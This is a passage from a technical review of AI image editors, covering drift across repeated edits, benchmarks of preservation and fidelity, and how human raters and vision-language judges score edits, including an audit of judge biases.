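Their remedy takes fine detail from the current source and adds it back during the first 30% of the denoising steps, most strongly where the editor seems to be changing little. They compared it with existing editors by making ten successive edits to each of 70 pictures, half of them photographs. The table gives the LPIPS difference from the original picture, a language model's score for instruction following, and a preference score based on 60 survey responses. MTC is an inversion-based editor.

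| Editor | Difference, turn 1 | Difference, turn 10 | Instruction following, turn 10 | Preference (3 to 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image | 0.24 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 5.2 |
| Qwen-Image with FreqEdit | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.78 | 7.4 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.80 | 4.9 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext with FreqEdit | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.79 | 6.9 |
| Nano Banana | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.84 | 7.3 |
| MTC | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 6.2 |

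These differences include requested changes, such as new backgrounds and styles, so they don't measure drift alone. For example, MTC drifted little after the first turn partly because it carried out fewer of the edits. FreqEdit's improvement is more convincing because its instruction following declined only slightly.

The filtering test is weaker evidence for the role of the prior. A smoothed or over-sharpened photograph has lost some detail, but it also differs from the clean pictures the editor was trained on. The editor might fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because detail is missing.

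### Training an editor on its own output

Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny (2026) start from this second explanation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing*. Editors train on clean sources, but after the first turn they work on their own slightly damaged outputs. *ACEdit* (2026) gives the same explanation.

Zhao and colleagues therefore train the editor on damaged copies that it makes itself. They give it a clean picture and repeatedly tell it to "Make everything unchanged", which leaves a worn copy with roughly the same content. The training then alternates between two tasks. In the identity task, the editor receives the worn copy with the same no-change instruction and learns to reproduce the copy as it is. (Asking it to restore the clean original proved too hard.) In the editing task, it receives the worn copy with a real instruction e, and the training minimises

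‖v_S(y, worn copy, e) − v_T(y, clean original, e)‖²

Here y is a half-finished picture, v_S is the prediction of the editor being trained, and v_T is the prediction of a frozen version that is given the clean original. The editor so learns to edit a worn picture as it would have edited a clean one. The method needs about 2,000 pictures with instructions but no examples of finished edits.

They tested it on 100 sessions of ten edits each, six local and four affecting the whole picture. GPT-4o judged every turn. The first number in each cell is the share of sessions in which all ten turns succeeded. The second is the share that had collapsed by turn ten, meaning the judge had found visible damage in two consecutive turns.

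| Editor | Unmodified | With FreqEdit | With VAE-LFA | With self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 3% / 55% | 1% / 54% | 10% / 36% | 44% / 2% |
| FireRed-Image-Edit | 15% / 61% | 0% / 73% | 37% / 33% | 52% / 3% |
| FLUX.2-klein-base | 12% / 25% | 1% / 54% | 16% / 24% | 38% / 4% |

FreqEdit did well in its own comparison but made the editors less successful here. Liao and colleagues had warned that it works less well when one edit covers a large area, and four of the ten edits did. But FreqEdit also lowered success on a five-turn test made up mostly of local edits, so large edits can't be the whole reason. VAE-LFA helped by turn ten but reduced success in the first three turns, which fits its tendency to resist large changes.

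Self-distillation cut collapse on Qwen-Image-Edit from 55% to 2% with the autoencoder frozen, so repeated compression doesn't make collapse inevitable over ten turns. The damage may still have begun in the autoencoder, because the denoising network could have learned to compensate for the autoencoder's errors.

With the identity task removed, Qwen-Image-Edit still followed instructions well. All ten turns succeeded in 49% of sessions, and only 6% of sessions collapsed. But it began to change things that no instruction mentioned. In one session a chef's appearance shifted from the first turn, and by the tenth the chef looked like someone else, so an editor can evidently avoid most of the noise without preserving a person's identity. In another session, an aircraft changed position and orientation. The editor's score on a separate test of single edits fell from 4.49 to 3.88.

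The success rate did not reflect this because the judge compared the preserved parts of each picture mainly with the previous turn, so a chef who changes slightly every time can pass ten such checks. The two sessions are examples, so they don't show how often identity drifts, but the lower single-edit score supports the same conclusion. When the editing task was removed instead, no session succeeded throughout and 80% collapsed, so learning to copy is not enough to make an editor stable.

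Newer commercial models did far better. GPT-Image-2 completed all ten turns in 96% of sessions and Nano Banana Pro in 91%, and neither collapsed. Tang and colleagues did see decay in Nano Banana Pro within ten steps, but they were looking for noise in finely textured 2K images. Zhao and colleagues counted only damage that GPT-4o rated as serious, so a picture could have grown visibly noisy without counting as collapsed.

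Access to the original also matters. VINCIE, an editor trained on video, completed all ten turns in 47% of sessions when it received the full editing history, but in 9% when it received only the previous picture. Tang and colleagues found no such benefit when they kept Nano Banana Pro in a single chat that contained its earlier, cleaner pictures. An editor may need training to use the history.

### Telling compression damage from a learned prior

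If the latent is passed to the next turn without being decoded, compression between turns cannot cause drift. In a longer test, Libman and colleagues try both this setup and one that passes on an ordinary 8-bit image each time, repeating "Keep the image as is." for fifty turns on 197 pictures. Any drift that remains without decoding must come from the denoising. A prior could cause it, but so could too few denoising steps, as in *FlowCast*, or unfamiliar inputs.

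Even a change of content can have a mundane cause. Nano Banana Pro almost always cropped the picture slightly at the first copy, probably because it can only produce certain image sizes. In an example from *ConserveEdit* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026), repeated edits with Qwen-Image-Edit zoomed in on the scene and repainted it. Cropping and zooming are not compression damage, but they are not good evidence of a preference for certain kinds of picture either.

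Evidence for a prior has to come from the direction of the drift. Psychologists use a similar idea in iterated learning, where each person learns from the answers of the one before. *Quantifying Human Priors over Social and Navigation Networks* (2024) explains that, under some assumptions, such a chain settles into the participants' shared prior distribution, wherever it began. An image editor may not meet those assumptions, but the comparison suggests a test. If a prior drives the drift, chains that start from different pictures should become more alike in the same respects.

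*Investigating Associational Biases in Inter-Model Communication of Large Generative Models* (2026) looked for this kind of movement in a loop where one model describes a picture and another draws a new one from the description. The apparent gender, ethnicity and age of the people drifted. In a small additional run that began from text, with five rounds per emotion, most of the people looked female, young and light-skinned. Only words pass from one round to the next, so compression damage can't accumulate and the models must be supplying the new content. But a description omits nearly everything about a face, so the drawing model has to invent much more than an editor that can see the photograph.

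None of the editor experiments measured the direction of drift in photographs of faces. An experiment could run no-change prompts on matched portraits with and without wrinkles, pass the latent from one turn to the next without decoding it, and count the wrinkles after each turn. A prior for smooth skin should remove wrinkles from the wrinkled portraits without adding any to the others, while random errors should sometimes add them.

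## Benchmarks that compare pixels and regions

Testing an ordinary edit, unlike testing a no-change prompt, requires a rule for which pixels may change. Pixel-comparison benchmarks divide each image into a region that may change and a protected region, then compare the protected region with the source image.

### Aligning, masking and comparing

*GIE-Bench* (Qian, Lu and colleagues, 2025) applies this procedure mainly to photographs. It first aligns the two pictures, because an editor may shift or stretch the whole scene, so that even well-preserved pixels no longer match the originals in position. Software finds distinctive points in both pictures, matches them, and moves, scales or skews the output until the matched points line up as closely as possible.

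The next step is to create a mask. A language model identifies the target, such as "the green bus", from the instruction. A detector draws a box around the best match, and a segmentation model traces the object's outline inside the box. Everything outside the outline is protected, and the software compares those pixels in the source and the output.

This comparison can't show whether the requested edit happened, so Qian and colleagues test that separately. They give GPT-4o the output and a multiple-choice question, such as what colour the mug is. On unedited pictures, its answers were right only 17% of the time, so a high score requires real edits.

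Alignment hides some changes that a user might notice. For example, the slight crop that Nano Banana Pro made when copying pictures would have little effect on the score.

### Five ways to measure a difference

Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Edit-GRPO*, define several measures for the protected region alone. The simplest is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between source and output over all protected pixels and their red, green and blue channels. Each channel runs from 0 to 255. PSNR, the peak signal-to-noise ratio, puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale in decibels:

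PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² ÷ MSE)

Halving the MSE adds about 3 decibels, so higher is better.

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares small windows of the two pictures by brightness, contrast and pattern. Identical pictures score 1. Xu and colleagues convert the pictures to greyscale first, so a change in hue that doesn't affect brightness does not lower the score.

LPIPS feeds both pictures to a network trained to recognise images and measures how much the network's internal responses to them differ. This makes it more sensitive to altered textures and shapes than a plain pixel difference, but it still measures similarity to the source.

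The last measure is the share of nearly unchanged pixels, which Xu and colleagues define as those whose differences in red, green and blue add up to less than 20.

Suppose one editor makes every protected pixel 3 levels brighter in each channel, while another changes 1% of the protected pixels by 40 levels in each channel and leaves the rest unchanged.

| Measure | Every pixel off by 3 | 1% of pixels off by 40 |
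|---|---|---|
| MSE | 9 | 16 |
| PSNR | 38.6 dB | 36.1 dB |
| Nearly unchanged pixels | 100% | 99% |
| PSNR of the worst 1% of pixels | 38.6 dB | 16.1 dB |

The outputs score about equally well in the first three rows, even though hardly anyone would notice the first change and the second could be a different face. In a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, 1% of the area is a square about 102 pixels wide, enough for the head of someone in the background. SSIM has the same weakness, because its average over the picture would still be about 0.99 even if it fell to zero throughout that square.

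A cut-off can also reverse the result when a shift grows only slightly. If every channel shifts by 6 levels, the differences across the three channels add up to 18, and every pixel counts as unchanged. At 7 levels they add up to 21, and every pixel counts as changed, although PSNR falls only from 32.6 to 31.2 dB.

Scoring the worst area separately, as in the last row, does expose the altered face. *What Makes a 3D Scene Editable?* (Patro, Mehra and Bhatia, 2026) takes a similar approach to 3D scene editors, scoring the narrow ring around the target separately because a thin but visible halo would vanish in an average over a large picture.

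### Over-editing in an early GPT Image model

Qian and colleagues tested ten editors on 1,080 edits of 856 pictures. The editors are now old, but their scores show how much the choice of measure matters. The table gives the scores of four editors. Its last column compares the content of the protected region before and after the edit, with 1 as a perfect match. The comparison uses CLIP, a model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, which are closer together when the meanings are related.

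| Editor | Correct edits | PSNR, protected region | CLIP, protected region |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 85.0% | 13.4 dB | 0.949 |
| OmniGen | 60.7% | 12.7 dB | 0.894 |
| MagicBrush | 48.3% | 20.5 dB | 0.949 |
| OneDiffusion | 29.8% | 26.2 dB | 0.981 |

GPT-Image-1 made by far the most correct edits. It ranked third of ten on CLIP but eighth on PSNR, which suggests that it usually kept the same things in the picture but redrew them. Qian and colleagues found altered background textures, shifted lighting and distorted objects near the edges. Some of the pixel error may come from shifts in position, because a redrawn scene may not line up with the original even after alignment.

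OneDiffusion had the best preservation scores but failed more than two thirds of the edits. Its scores are weak evidence of precision, since an editor that attempts fewer changes is also less likely to damage the rest of the image.

Qian and colleagues checked the measures by having four people rate the outputs for 100 of the edits. The rankings of editors by masked CLIP and masked PSNR agreed closely with the human rankings, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.91. This supports using the measures to compare editors, but not to judge a single picture. The human ratings did not cover GPT-Image-1, which was not yet available through OpenAI's API. PSNR and CLIP disagreed most on that editor.

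### Exact regions from source files

For photographs, both the mask and the alignment are estimates. *Beyond Plausibility* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating the mask by using pictures generated from code. Its benchmark, VeriEdit-Bench, contains 1,740 edits made from 153 source files: 48 vector graphics, 25 charts, 51 web pages and 29 slides.

Each edit changes a specified property in the source file, such as the fill colour of a door, and the file is rendered before and after the change with identical settings. Pixels that differ between the two renderings by more than a small colour tolerance form the permitted region, and all others are protected. The editor receives only the first rendering and the instruction.

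Anyone can check the permitted region by rendering both files again, without having to decide what the request implies. If an object moves, the region includes the place it left and the place it now occupies, along with any drop shadow.

The preservation score is the share of protected pixels that match the source, averaged over four colour tolerances. Fidelity measures how far the permitted region has moved towards the exact target. Both run from 0 to 100. A separate check rejects outputs that differ from the source only by a negligible amount, noise or blur, or a colour shift over the whole picture.

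| Editor | Preservation | Fidelity | Outputs rejected by the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 91.6 | 3.8 | 21.0% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 87.2 | 12.2 | 6.7% |
| FireRed-Edit | 85.1 | 13.4 | 5.5% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 84.5 | 37.1 | 1.3% |
| Step1X-Edit | 82.8 | 5.2 | 7.6% |
| FLUX.2-dev | 82.6 | 8.2 | 7.1% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 82.1 | 9.4 | 8.0% |
| FLUX.2-klein | 78.8 | 4.9 | 6.9% |
| BAGEL | 68.8 | 6.7 | 6.4% |
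| OmniGen2 | 60.5 | 5.2 | 6.3% |
| InstructPix2Pix | 39.2 | 2.4 | 3.2% |

FLUX.1 Kontext had the highest preservation score, but it was second to last on fidelity, and the check rejected about a fifth of its outputs. When asked to recolour four series in a chart, it returned the chart unchanged. An exact copy of the source always scores 100 for preservation and 0 for fidelity, so a high preservation score alone doesn't show that a model edits carefully.

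For this reason the overall score is a harmonic mean, which is zero if any of its parts is zero. The other two parts are localisation, which measures how well the changed area matches the intended one, and magnitude, which measures the strength and direction of the change. An exact copy scores zero on both, but an ordinary average of the four parts would still give it 25 points out of 100.

An editor can score low on fidelity even when it changes the permitted region. Of all outputs with an overall score of zero, 87% had measurably changed that region without bringing it any closer to the target. The standard is strict because an instruction may specify an exact colour code or a shift of an exact number of pixels.

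An editor can make the requested change and also alter parts of the image it should have left alone. Wang and colleagues looked at 401 outputs in which GPT-Image-2 had come reasonably close to the requested colour, and one in eight scored below 50 for preservation.

### What a preservation score of 85 means

Deliberate errors help to calibrate the fidelity and preservation scores, and they show that the two respond to different mistakes. On eight source files, Wang and colleagues made the requested change but also recoloured one extra group of elements. Fidelity stayed at 96.4, while preservation dropped to 71.7. When they instead swapped the requested colours between the right elements, preservation stayed at 100 and fidelity fell to 2.9.

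Compression also lowers scores. Just passing the correct targets for 110 edits through the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an old image generator, lowered preservation to 93.3. JPEG compression at quality 85 lowered it only to 98.1, and shifting the whole picture by one pixel lowered it only to 98.9. An editor's score in the mid-80s probably reflects some damage of this kind as well as redrawn content, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

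The average also depends on the kind of picture. On recolouring tasks, GPT-Image-2 scored 95.7 for preservation on charts and 69.6 on web pages, while FLUX.2-dev scored 96.5 on charts and 62.0 on web pages. The charts and web pages differed in many ways, so the reason for the lower web page scores is unclear from this comparison.

Small edits changed the most area relative to what was permitted. When the permitted region covered less than 0.1% of the picture, the changed area was typically 84 times as large as that region. It was about 11 times as large for regions covering between 0.1% and 1% of the picture, and about the same size for regions covering at least a quarter. Small edits also involved different operations and content from larger ones, so size may not be the whole cause.

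The problem of the altered face also occurs here. On one web page, FLUX.2-dev recoloured the right elements in the wrong shade of purple, while Step1X-Edit left those elements green and repainted unrelated parts of the page. Their preservation scores were nearly the same, at 93.7 and 93.3, but their localisation scores differed more, at 82.6 for FLUX.2-dev and 60.9 for Step1X-Edit.

Wang and colleagues found this pair while comparing their scores with those of *PaintBench* (2026), which also uses exact targets. Its 1,920 problems consist mostly of computer-generated shapes. For each colour tolerance, PaintBench divides the number of correctly edited pixels by the size of the edit region plus the number of protected pixels wrongly changed, then averages the results across tolerances. The best of 11 models scored 17.1%. Wang and colleagues found 416 pairs of outputs that scored almost identically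 on PaintBench's measures, but more than half of them differed by at least 20 points in localisation or magnitude.

Exact targets are harder to get for photographs because there is no source file to edit, and many different outputs can satisfy a request such as "add glasses". Both benchmarks therefore give good evidence that current editors change things they were told to leave alone, but poor evidence about changes to skin, faces or bodies.

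### Attributes that reach the wrong object

A pixel score can show that a protected object changed, but not whether the request influenced how it changed. *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (Mun, Nam and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALE-Bench to measure that influence. The benchmark contains 3,000 edits of colour, material or object type, applied to one, two or three objects at a time.

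In one example from Mun and colleagues, the edit should turn a yellow pepper into a red pumpkin and a red pepper into a golden apple. A green pepper that wasn't part of the request also turned golden. They call this target-external leakage and measure it as the CLIP similarity between the protected part of the output and the words for each new object. The apple also came out partly red and pumpkin-like. They call this target-internal leakage and measure it by comparing each edited object with the words meant for the others. Lower scores are better on both measures.

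Four older editing methods scored between 19.6 and 21.5 for external leakage and between 16.7 and 17.4 for internal leakage. Mun and colleagues' method scored 16.0 for external leakage and 15.3 for internal leakage. The methods differed more in the PSNR of the protected region, which was 30.0 dB for Mun and colleagues' method and at most 16.7 dB for the others.

The scores are hard to interpret because even an untouched background would score above zero, since CLIP finds some similarity between almost any picture and any phrase. The measure also misses unrequested changes unrelated to the words of the request. It should rise when a green pepper turns golden, but there is no reason for it to rise when the editor smooths a bystander's skin. ALE-Bench therefore tests for attention leakage and similar faults, but is a poor test of the learned prior. It also uses only 20 source pictures.

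### Balancing preservation against modification

If preservation must be read beside edit success, a single number needs to reward both. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Preservation and Modification*, propose one called BPM. A language model first extracts the old object, the new object, and any change of size or position from the instruction. Detection and segmentation models then find the old object in the source and the new one in the output. Everything outside both outlines is protected. The score is

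BPM = 0.7 × (preservation + modification) + 0.3 × (position + size)

The preservation score is based on the pixel distance between the original and edited images in the protected region. The modification score uses CLIP to test whether the object changed in the direction the words describe. Position and size each score 1 if they match the instruction and 0 if they don't.

Li and colleagues tested the metric on sets of three pictures: a good edit, the source with random noise added, and a new picture generated from the instruction alone. A sound metric should rank the good edit first. The table shows how often each metric ranked each picture first.

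| Metric | Noisy copy | Good edit | New picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Pixel distance | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| CLIP match to the text | 4% | 13% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| BPM | 12% | 87% | 1% |

The noisy near-copy got the best LPIPS score every time. LPIPS measures similarity to the source, and the noisy copy was more similar to it than any picture in which the edit had succeeded. This is a reason not to use LPIPS alone to rank editors. It doesn't show that LPIPS is bad at measuring damage in a protected region, because the test applied LPIPS to the whole picture.

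Li and colleagues also compared the metrics with human preferences between pairs of outputs from early editors, such as InstructPix2Pix and DALL-E 2. For local edits, BPM matched human preferences 80% of the time, GPT-4o 75% and plain pixel distance 70%. When people rated preservation alone, BPM's masked distance matched their judgments at most 1.4 percentage points more often than the unmasked distance did, so most of BPM's lead must come from the parts that check the edit itself.

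Adding the parts together also gives an editor points for making no edit. Suppose the instruction is to recolour a car and the editor returns the photograph untouched. If the detector still finds the car, the copy gets full marks for preservation, position and size, so it scores 1.3 out of 2 even with zero for modification. The harmonic mean in VeriEdit-Bench would give it zero.

### Where masks fail

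The simplest way these benchmarks can fail is by using a mask that outlines the edit's target badly. Qian and colleagues kept 1,080 of 6,000 pairs of pictures and instructions after removing those with inaccurate masks or unclear instructions and balancing the categories. Their results therefore describe edits whose targets software can outline accurately.

Xu and colleagues automatically discard pictures in which the permitted region covers less than 1% of the image, since this usually means the segmentation model missed the object. The rule is sensible, but it would also remove genuine small edits, which had the most spill relative to their size in VeriEdit-Bench.

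They also combine the target's outline in the source with its outline in the output, as Li and colleagues do, so that a moved or enlarged object doesn't count as damage. The editor's output therefore affects how much of the picture is checked. If the request is for a small hat and the editor adds one that hides the sitter's hair and half the wall, the mask expands to cover the whole hat, and less of the picture is checked for damage. BPM's size score may miss this because an added object has no earlier size to compare with.

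Shadows and reflections cause the opposite error, where the score penalises a correct edit. An editor that removes a lamp and its glow on the wall loses points for changing pixels outside the lamp's outline, while one that leaves the glow does not. Küchler and colleagues solved this problem for lighting by using paired photographs, but such pairs exist for few other kinds of edit.

Moving or removing an object also exposes background that was hidden in the source image. Patro and colleagues exclude these areas from the comparison with the original because any difference there may be part of a valid edit. In a photograph, the AI editor invents the newly exposed background, so it cannot be evaluated with a pixel score.

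A style change can alter every pixel, which leaves no part of the image that should stay identical. Xu and colleagues drop style, tone and text edits from their preservation scores, and Patro and colleagues report global style edits separately. Mun and colleagues exclude style and pose changes, as well as added and deleted objects, because it is unclear what would count as leakage in these edits. If an editor turned a portrait into a watercolour and also slimmed the sitter's face, none of these region-based scores would detect the slimming.

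Even if the mask outlines the target perfectly, the preservation score doesn't measure unrequested changes to the target itself. One sample instruction in GIE-Bench is to make a woman smile, and the test question is whether she is smiling. If the mask covers the whole woman, an editor could add the smile, lighten her skin and lower her neckline, and still get full marks for both the edit and preservation.

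## Judgements by people and by vision-language models

A pixel score does not detect a lowered neckline if the mask covers the whole person, but someone comparing the two photographs would probably notice it. Researchers therefore also collect ratings from people and from vision-language judges, which are models that score an edit based on the pictures and the request. The results depend on which requests the researchers choose and what they ask about each edit.

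### Real requests from Reddit

*Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks* (2026) draws on 82,976 requests and 305,806 human-made edits posted between 2013 and early 2025 on r/PhotoshopRequest, a Reddit forum where people ask others to alter their photographs. More than half of the requests concerned people, and the most common action was removing something. *REALEDIT* (2025), another collection of Reddit requests, notes that the research dataset MagicBrush instead leans heavily towards adding objects. People seldom ask for that, because they usually include what they want when they take the picture.

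The researchers selected 328 requests for rating, in roughly equal numbers from three levels of creative freedom. A low-creativity request, such as removing a passer-by, has one fairly predictable result, while "make this image look magical" could have many different results. They made AI edits with 49 tools, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and SeedEdit. Each rater saw the original, the request, one human edit and one AI edit, without knowing which was which, and picked the better edit or called a tie. The 122 raters, a third of them professional image editors, cast 4,359 votes. Human edits won 66.0% of them and AI edits 25.8%.

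The study estimates from these votes that AI could satisfy 33.35% of everyday requests. It adds AI wins and ties for each of 15 kinds of action, then weights the sums by how common each action is on the forum. A request therefore counts as satisfied when a rater liked the AI edit at least as much as one human edit. This may not match the requester's own view, since an AI edit that pleases the requester can still lose to a skilled retoucher's edit, and one that ties with a poor human edit may not please the requester or anyone else.

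The study's abstract attributes the figure to "the best AI editors", but the calculation pools the votes on all the tools, including InstructPix2Pix, which won less than 10% of its comparisons. Applying the same weights to SeedEdit alone gives about 45%. SeedEdit was the strongest of the three main editors.

AI edits did worst on precise, low-creativity requests, winning 21.1% of votes compared with 30.7% on high-creativity ones. This may be because raters of open-ended edits cared more about originality than detail. Precise requests also make unrequested changes harder to excuse, such as a new sky when someone asked only to remove a sign.

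Many of the extra changes were cosmetic. The tools smoothed people's skin and restored pets' damaged eyes, and SeedEdit and GPT-4o improved a dog's face when the user had asked them only to remove something else. A model that predicts how attractive people will find a picture gave the source photographs an average score of 5.32, the AI edits 5.56 and the human edits 5.18.

Raters did not always penalize unrequested changes. The researchers inspected the 50 AI edits with the highest win rates and found changes irrelevant to the request in 22% of them. In one example of the problem, SeedEdit added buildings to a city when asked to remove two cartoon characters and a play button. Win rates therefore don't measure how often an editor makes unrequested changes, because an edit can contain one and still win.

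### Newer human ratings

The tools in that study are now old, and newer work on real requests measures other things. *GoldiBench* (2026) draws on 960 posts from editing forums, some as recent as September 2026, but uses only their text, to see whether people name the tool and the amount they want. In *Semantically Aligned Gradient-Driven Context-Preserving Image Editing* (2026), 30 people compared editors on Reddit requests and picked the best output for each. Their choices rank the editors but don't show whether the best output was good enough. Participants in *I'm happy even though it's not real* (2026), a small study of photographs and memory, made 133 edit requests, of which 16 were unsuccessful. That suggests a success rate well above one in three, but the study counted whether the edit worked and did not compare the results with a human retoucher's. The one-third figure is best treated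 as a record of early 2025, and it has no current equivalent.

*TECCI* provides more detailed recent ratings. Google researchers deliberately chose difficult edits for it and left out close-ups of people. Five raters scored each output from 1 to 5 on instruction following, consistency with the source, and visual quality. An edit passed a criterion if its average score was at least 4.5. In a separate test, raters saw two editors' outputs side by side and chose the one they preferred. The researchers converted these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and are higher for editors that win more often. The table gives the results for the requests the researchers wrote by hand.

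| Editor | Instruction following | Consistency | Visual quality | Passed all three | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 39.0% | 34.5% | 36.0% | 19.7% | 1045 |
| Nano Banana 2 | 37.7% | 30.6% | 37.7% | 17.7% | 1055 |
| Grok Imagine Pro | 37.4% | 33.2% | 33.6% | 14.7% | 987 |
| Seedream 5.0 Lite | 32.6% | 29.5% | 21.1% | 10.3% | 941 |
| GPT Image 1.5 | 29.9% | 8.3% | 20.8% | 4.9% | 971 |

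GPT Image 1.5 passed on consistency less than a third as often as Seedream 5.0 Lite and did slightly worse on the other two criteria, yet its Elo rating is 30 points higher. That gap is small, equivalent to winning about 54 of 100 comparisons, and pass rates count only near-perfect edits, so GPT Image 1.5 may have had fewer outright failures. Still, asking people which picture they prefer did not reveal how much this editor over-edited.

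OpenAI has since replaced that model. PhotoWorkout's *We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* lists preserving the subject better among the main improvements in GPT Image 2.5, released in September 2026. But Ilyosbekov still found smoothed skin in version 2.6.

### How a vision-language judge scores an edit

A vision-language judge usually receives the source picture, the instruction, the output and a written scoring guide, and returns a score for each criterion. The criteria tend to be instruction following, consistency with the original and image quality, the same three that the survey *Instruction-based Image Editing* (2026) lists for human raters. Some judges instead compare two outputs and return a preference.

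The consistency score should fall when an editor makes an unrequested change, but many evaluations merge it with the other scores. Suppose one output scores 9 for following the instruction, 9 for quality and 4 for consistency, because the sitter now looks like someone else, and another output scores 7 on all three. The first output ranks higher, with a total of 22 against 21. Ranking by the lowest of the three scores would reverse the order.

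In *EditReward*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a judge with no separate consistency score. They collected over 200,000 human preference pairs from experts who scored outputs from 1 to 4 on instruction following and visual quality. The scoring guide included "no unprompted changes" under instruction following, along with accuracy and completeness. If an edit added the requested hat perfectly but also repainted the street, the expert had to reflect both in one instruction-following score, and the model learned from that score.

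Wu and colleagues found in their failure analysis that some edits with badly altered backgrounds still scored high. The mixed criterion and low resolution could both contribute to this. They shrank the training pictures to 448 by 448 pixels, and freckles or a distant face may disappear at that size.

On GenAI-Bench, a standard public test of agreement with human preferences, EditReward scored 65.7 and GPT-5 scored 59.6. But EditReward's performance varies widely with the kind of edit. In a comparison of judges in *GEditBench v2*, it scored 92.4 on chart edits, 59.0 on portrait beautification and 53.4 on requests to change the background. Gemini 3 Pro scored 94.7, 81.4 and 87.1. The background is supposed to change in those last requests, so the low score shows a related weakness and doesn't count the failures that Wu and colleagues describe. Developers also use such scores as training rewards,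 so training can reinforce errors that the judge fails to detect.

### What early judges overlooked

The Reddit researchers gave their pairs of human and AI edits to three judges: GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. People clearly preferred the human edits, while the judges split about evenly. To measure agreement, the researchers used Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

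A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The three judges had kappas between 0.18 and 0.23. On edits made by GPT-4o, kappa fell to about 0.05, and o1 chose those edits over the human ones 83.9% of the time.

Correcting for chance matters because raw agreement looks high whenever nearly all the answers are the same. In *Every Edit Its Own Budget* (2026), a paper on making editors faster, for 88.0% of edits a judge and 33 human raters agreed on whether the requested change had been made. Kappa was only 0.05, because 98% of the labels were "done". With so few failures in the sample, neither number shows whether the judge could spot one.

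The automatic judge in TECCI has the opposite imbalance. It matched the human raters' overall result with 74.7% accuracy, but those raters passed only about 17% of the edits. If the accuracy refers to pass or fail verdicts, a judge that failed every edit would have reached about 83%.

The Reddit researchers also examined 100 cases in which all three judges disagreed with people. In 18, the judges missed or ignored a change in the identity of a person or animal. In 15, they favoured a more dramatic edit with needless changes to backgrounds, colours or objects. Another 9 involved details that were not in the picture, and 48 were due to taste or other errors, including errors by the human raters.

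Sometimes a judge noticed an unrequested change but discounted it. One user wanted a morning sky added to a photograph of a hiker. Gemini chose the AI edit because the sky blended in better, although its explanation mentioned that the edit showed more of the path on the right, "which wasn't requested". The human rater chose the other edit. A separate consistency score would have recorded the problem, which the single verdict did not show.

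Models' written explanations are not a dependable substitute for scores. *EditInspector* (2025) compared models' comments on consistency with people's comments on the same edits and found that they shared at least one point in only 7% to 28% of cases.

### Testing judges with irrelevant cues

Judges have improved since then, and Huang, Song and Chen tested some of the newer ones in an October 2026 audit, *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?* They took 1,196 edits from five benchmarks and added 13 cues that should not affect how well an edit meets the request. Two cues changed only the judge's prompt, by naming the editor or claiming that earlier reviewers had rated the edit highly. One swapped the order in which the judge saw two edits. Six changed the picture's appearance by adding brightness, saturation, a warm filter, a black border, a watermark or a line of text. The other four drew a red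 box around the edited area, showed that area magnified in a corner, captioned the edit, or put an unrelated sticker elsewhere in the frame.

A score might drop because the judge is biased or because the cue damaged the edit, so Huang and colleagues had to rule out damage. They used three vision-language models to compare 110 examples of each cue with the uncued versions. For calibration, they also gave the models pictures that had only been re-saved as JPEGs, which the models should not flag, and pictures in which the edit had been blurred or partly undone. GPT-4o-mini proved a weak checker because it detected blur but almost never detected that an edit was completely gone. Human annotators then checked 30 examples of each visual cue. Only the magnified inset looked doubtful, and the researchers left it out of their totals.

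One audit covered GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Kimi K2.5, Qwen3.5 and VIEScore, an older scoring guide run on GPT-4o. Adding invented praise from earlier reviewers raised all five judges' scores on every criterion, by 0.2 to 0.7 points out of 10. In comparisons, the judges were told that 90% of people preferred a particular edit. Their agreement with people's actual choices fell by 19 to 29 percentage points when people had rejected that edit, and rose by 4 to 26 points when people had chosen it.

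Swapping the order of two edits reversed 60.9% of Qwen3.5's decisions, while repeating an identical question reversed 10.5%. Gemini 3.5 Flash was the most consistent, keeping the same preference in 90% of swaps. Asking in both orders and keeping only consistent answers helps most judges, but it gives no verdict on pairs where the two answers differ.

The visual cues also mostly reduced agreement with people. Across all the cues that altered scores, 33 of the 34 statistically significant changes in agreement were decreases. The red box had the most consistent effect. This is a problem because drawing a box is an obvious way to show a judge where to look.

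The audit told its annotators to ignore any added overlay, such as the sticker, and consider only the requested edit. But if an editor had added the sticker, it would be an unrequested change, and a good judge should lower the score for detail preservation. All five judges did, by 0.5 to 1.7 points. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't separate bias from a legitimate penalty of this kind. Scores for instruction adherence also fell by 0.6 to 1.0 points, which is a clearer fault because the sticker lay outside the edited area. So even when a judge reports separate scores, a flaw under one criterion can lower the score for another.

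### How far people agree

Human ratings are the standard for all these judges, but people disagree too. *VETO* (Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adds a faint pattern to a photograph to stop AI editors from altering it convincingly. To measure how often edits still succeeded, the researchers counted an edit as a success only if it met the request, made no important unrequested changes, kept the subject's identity and had no major visual defects.

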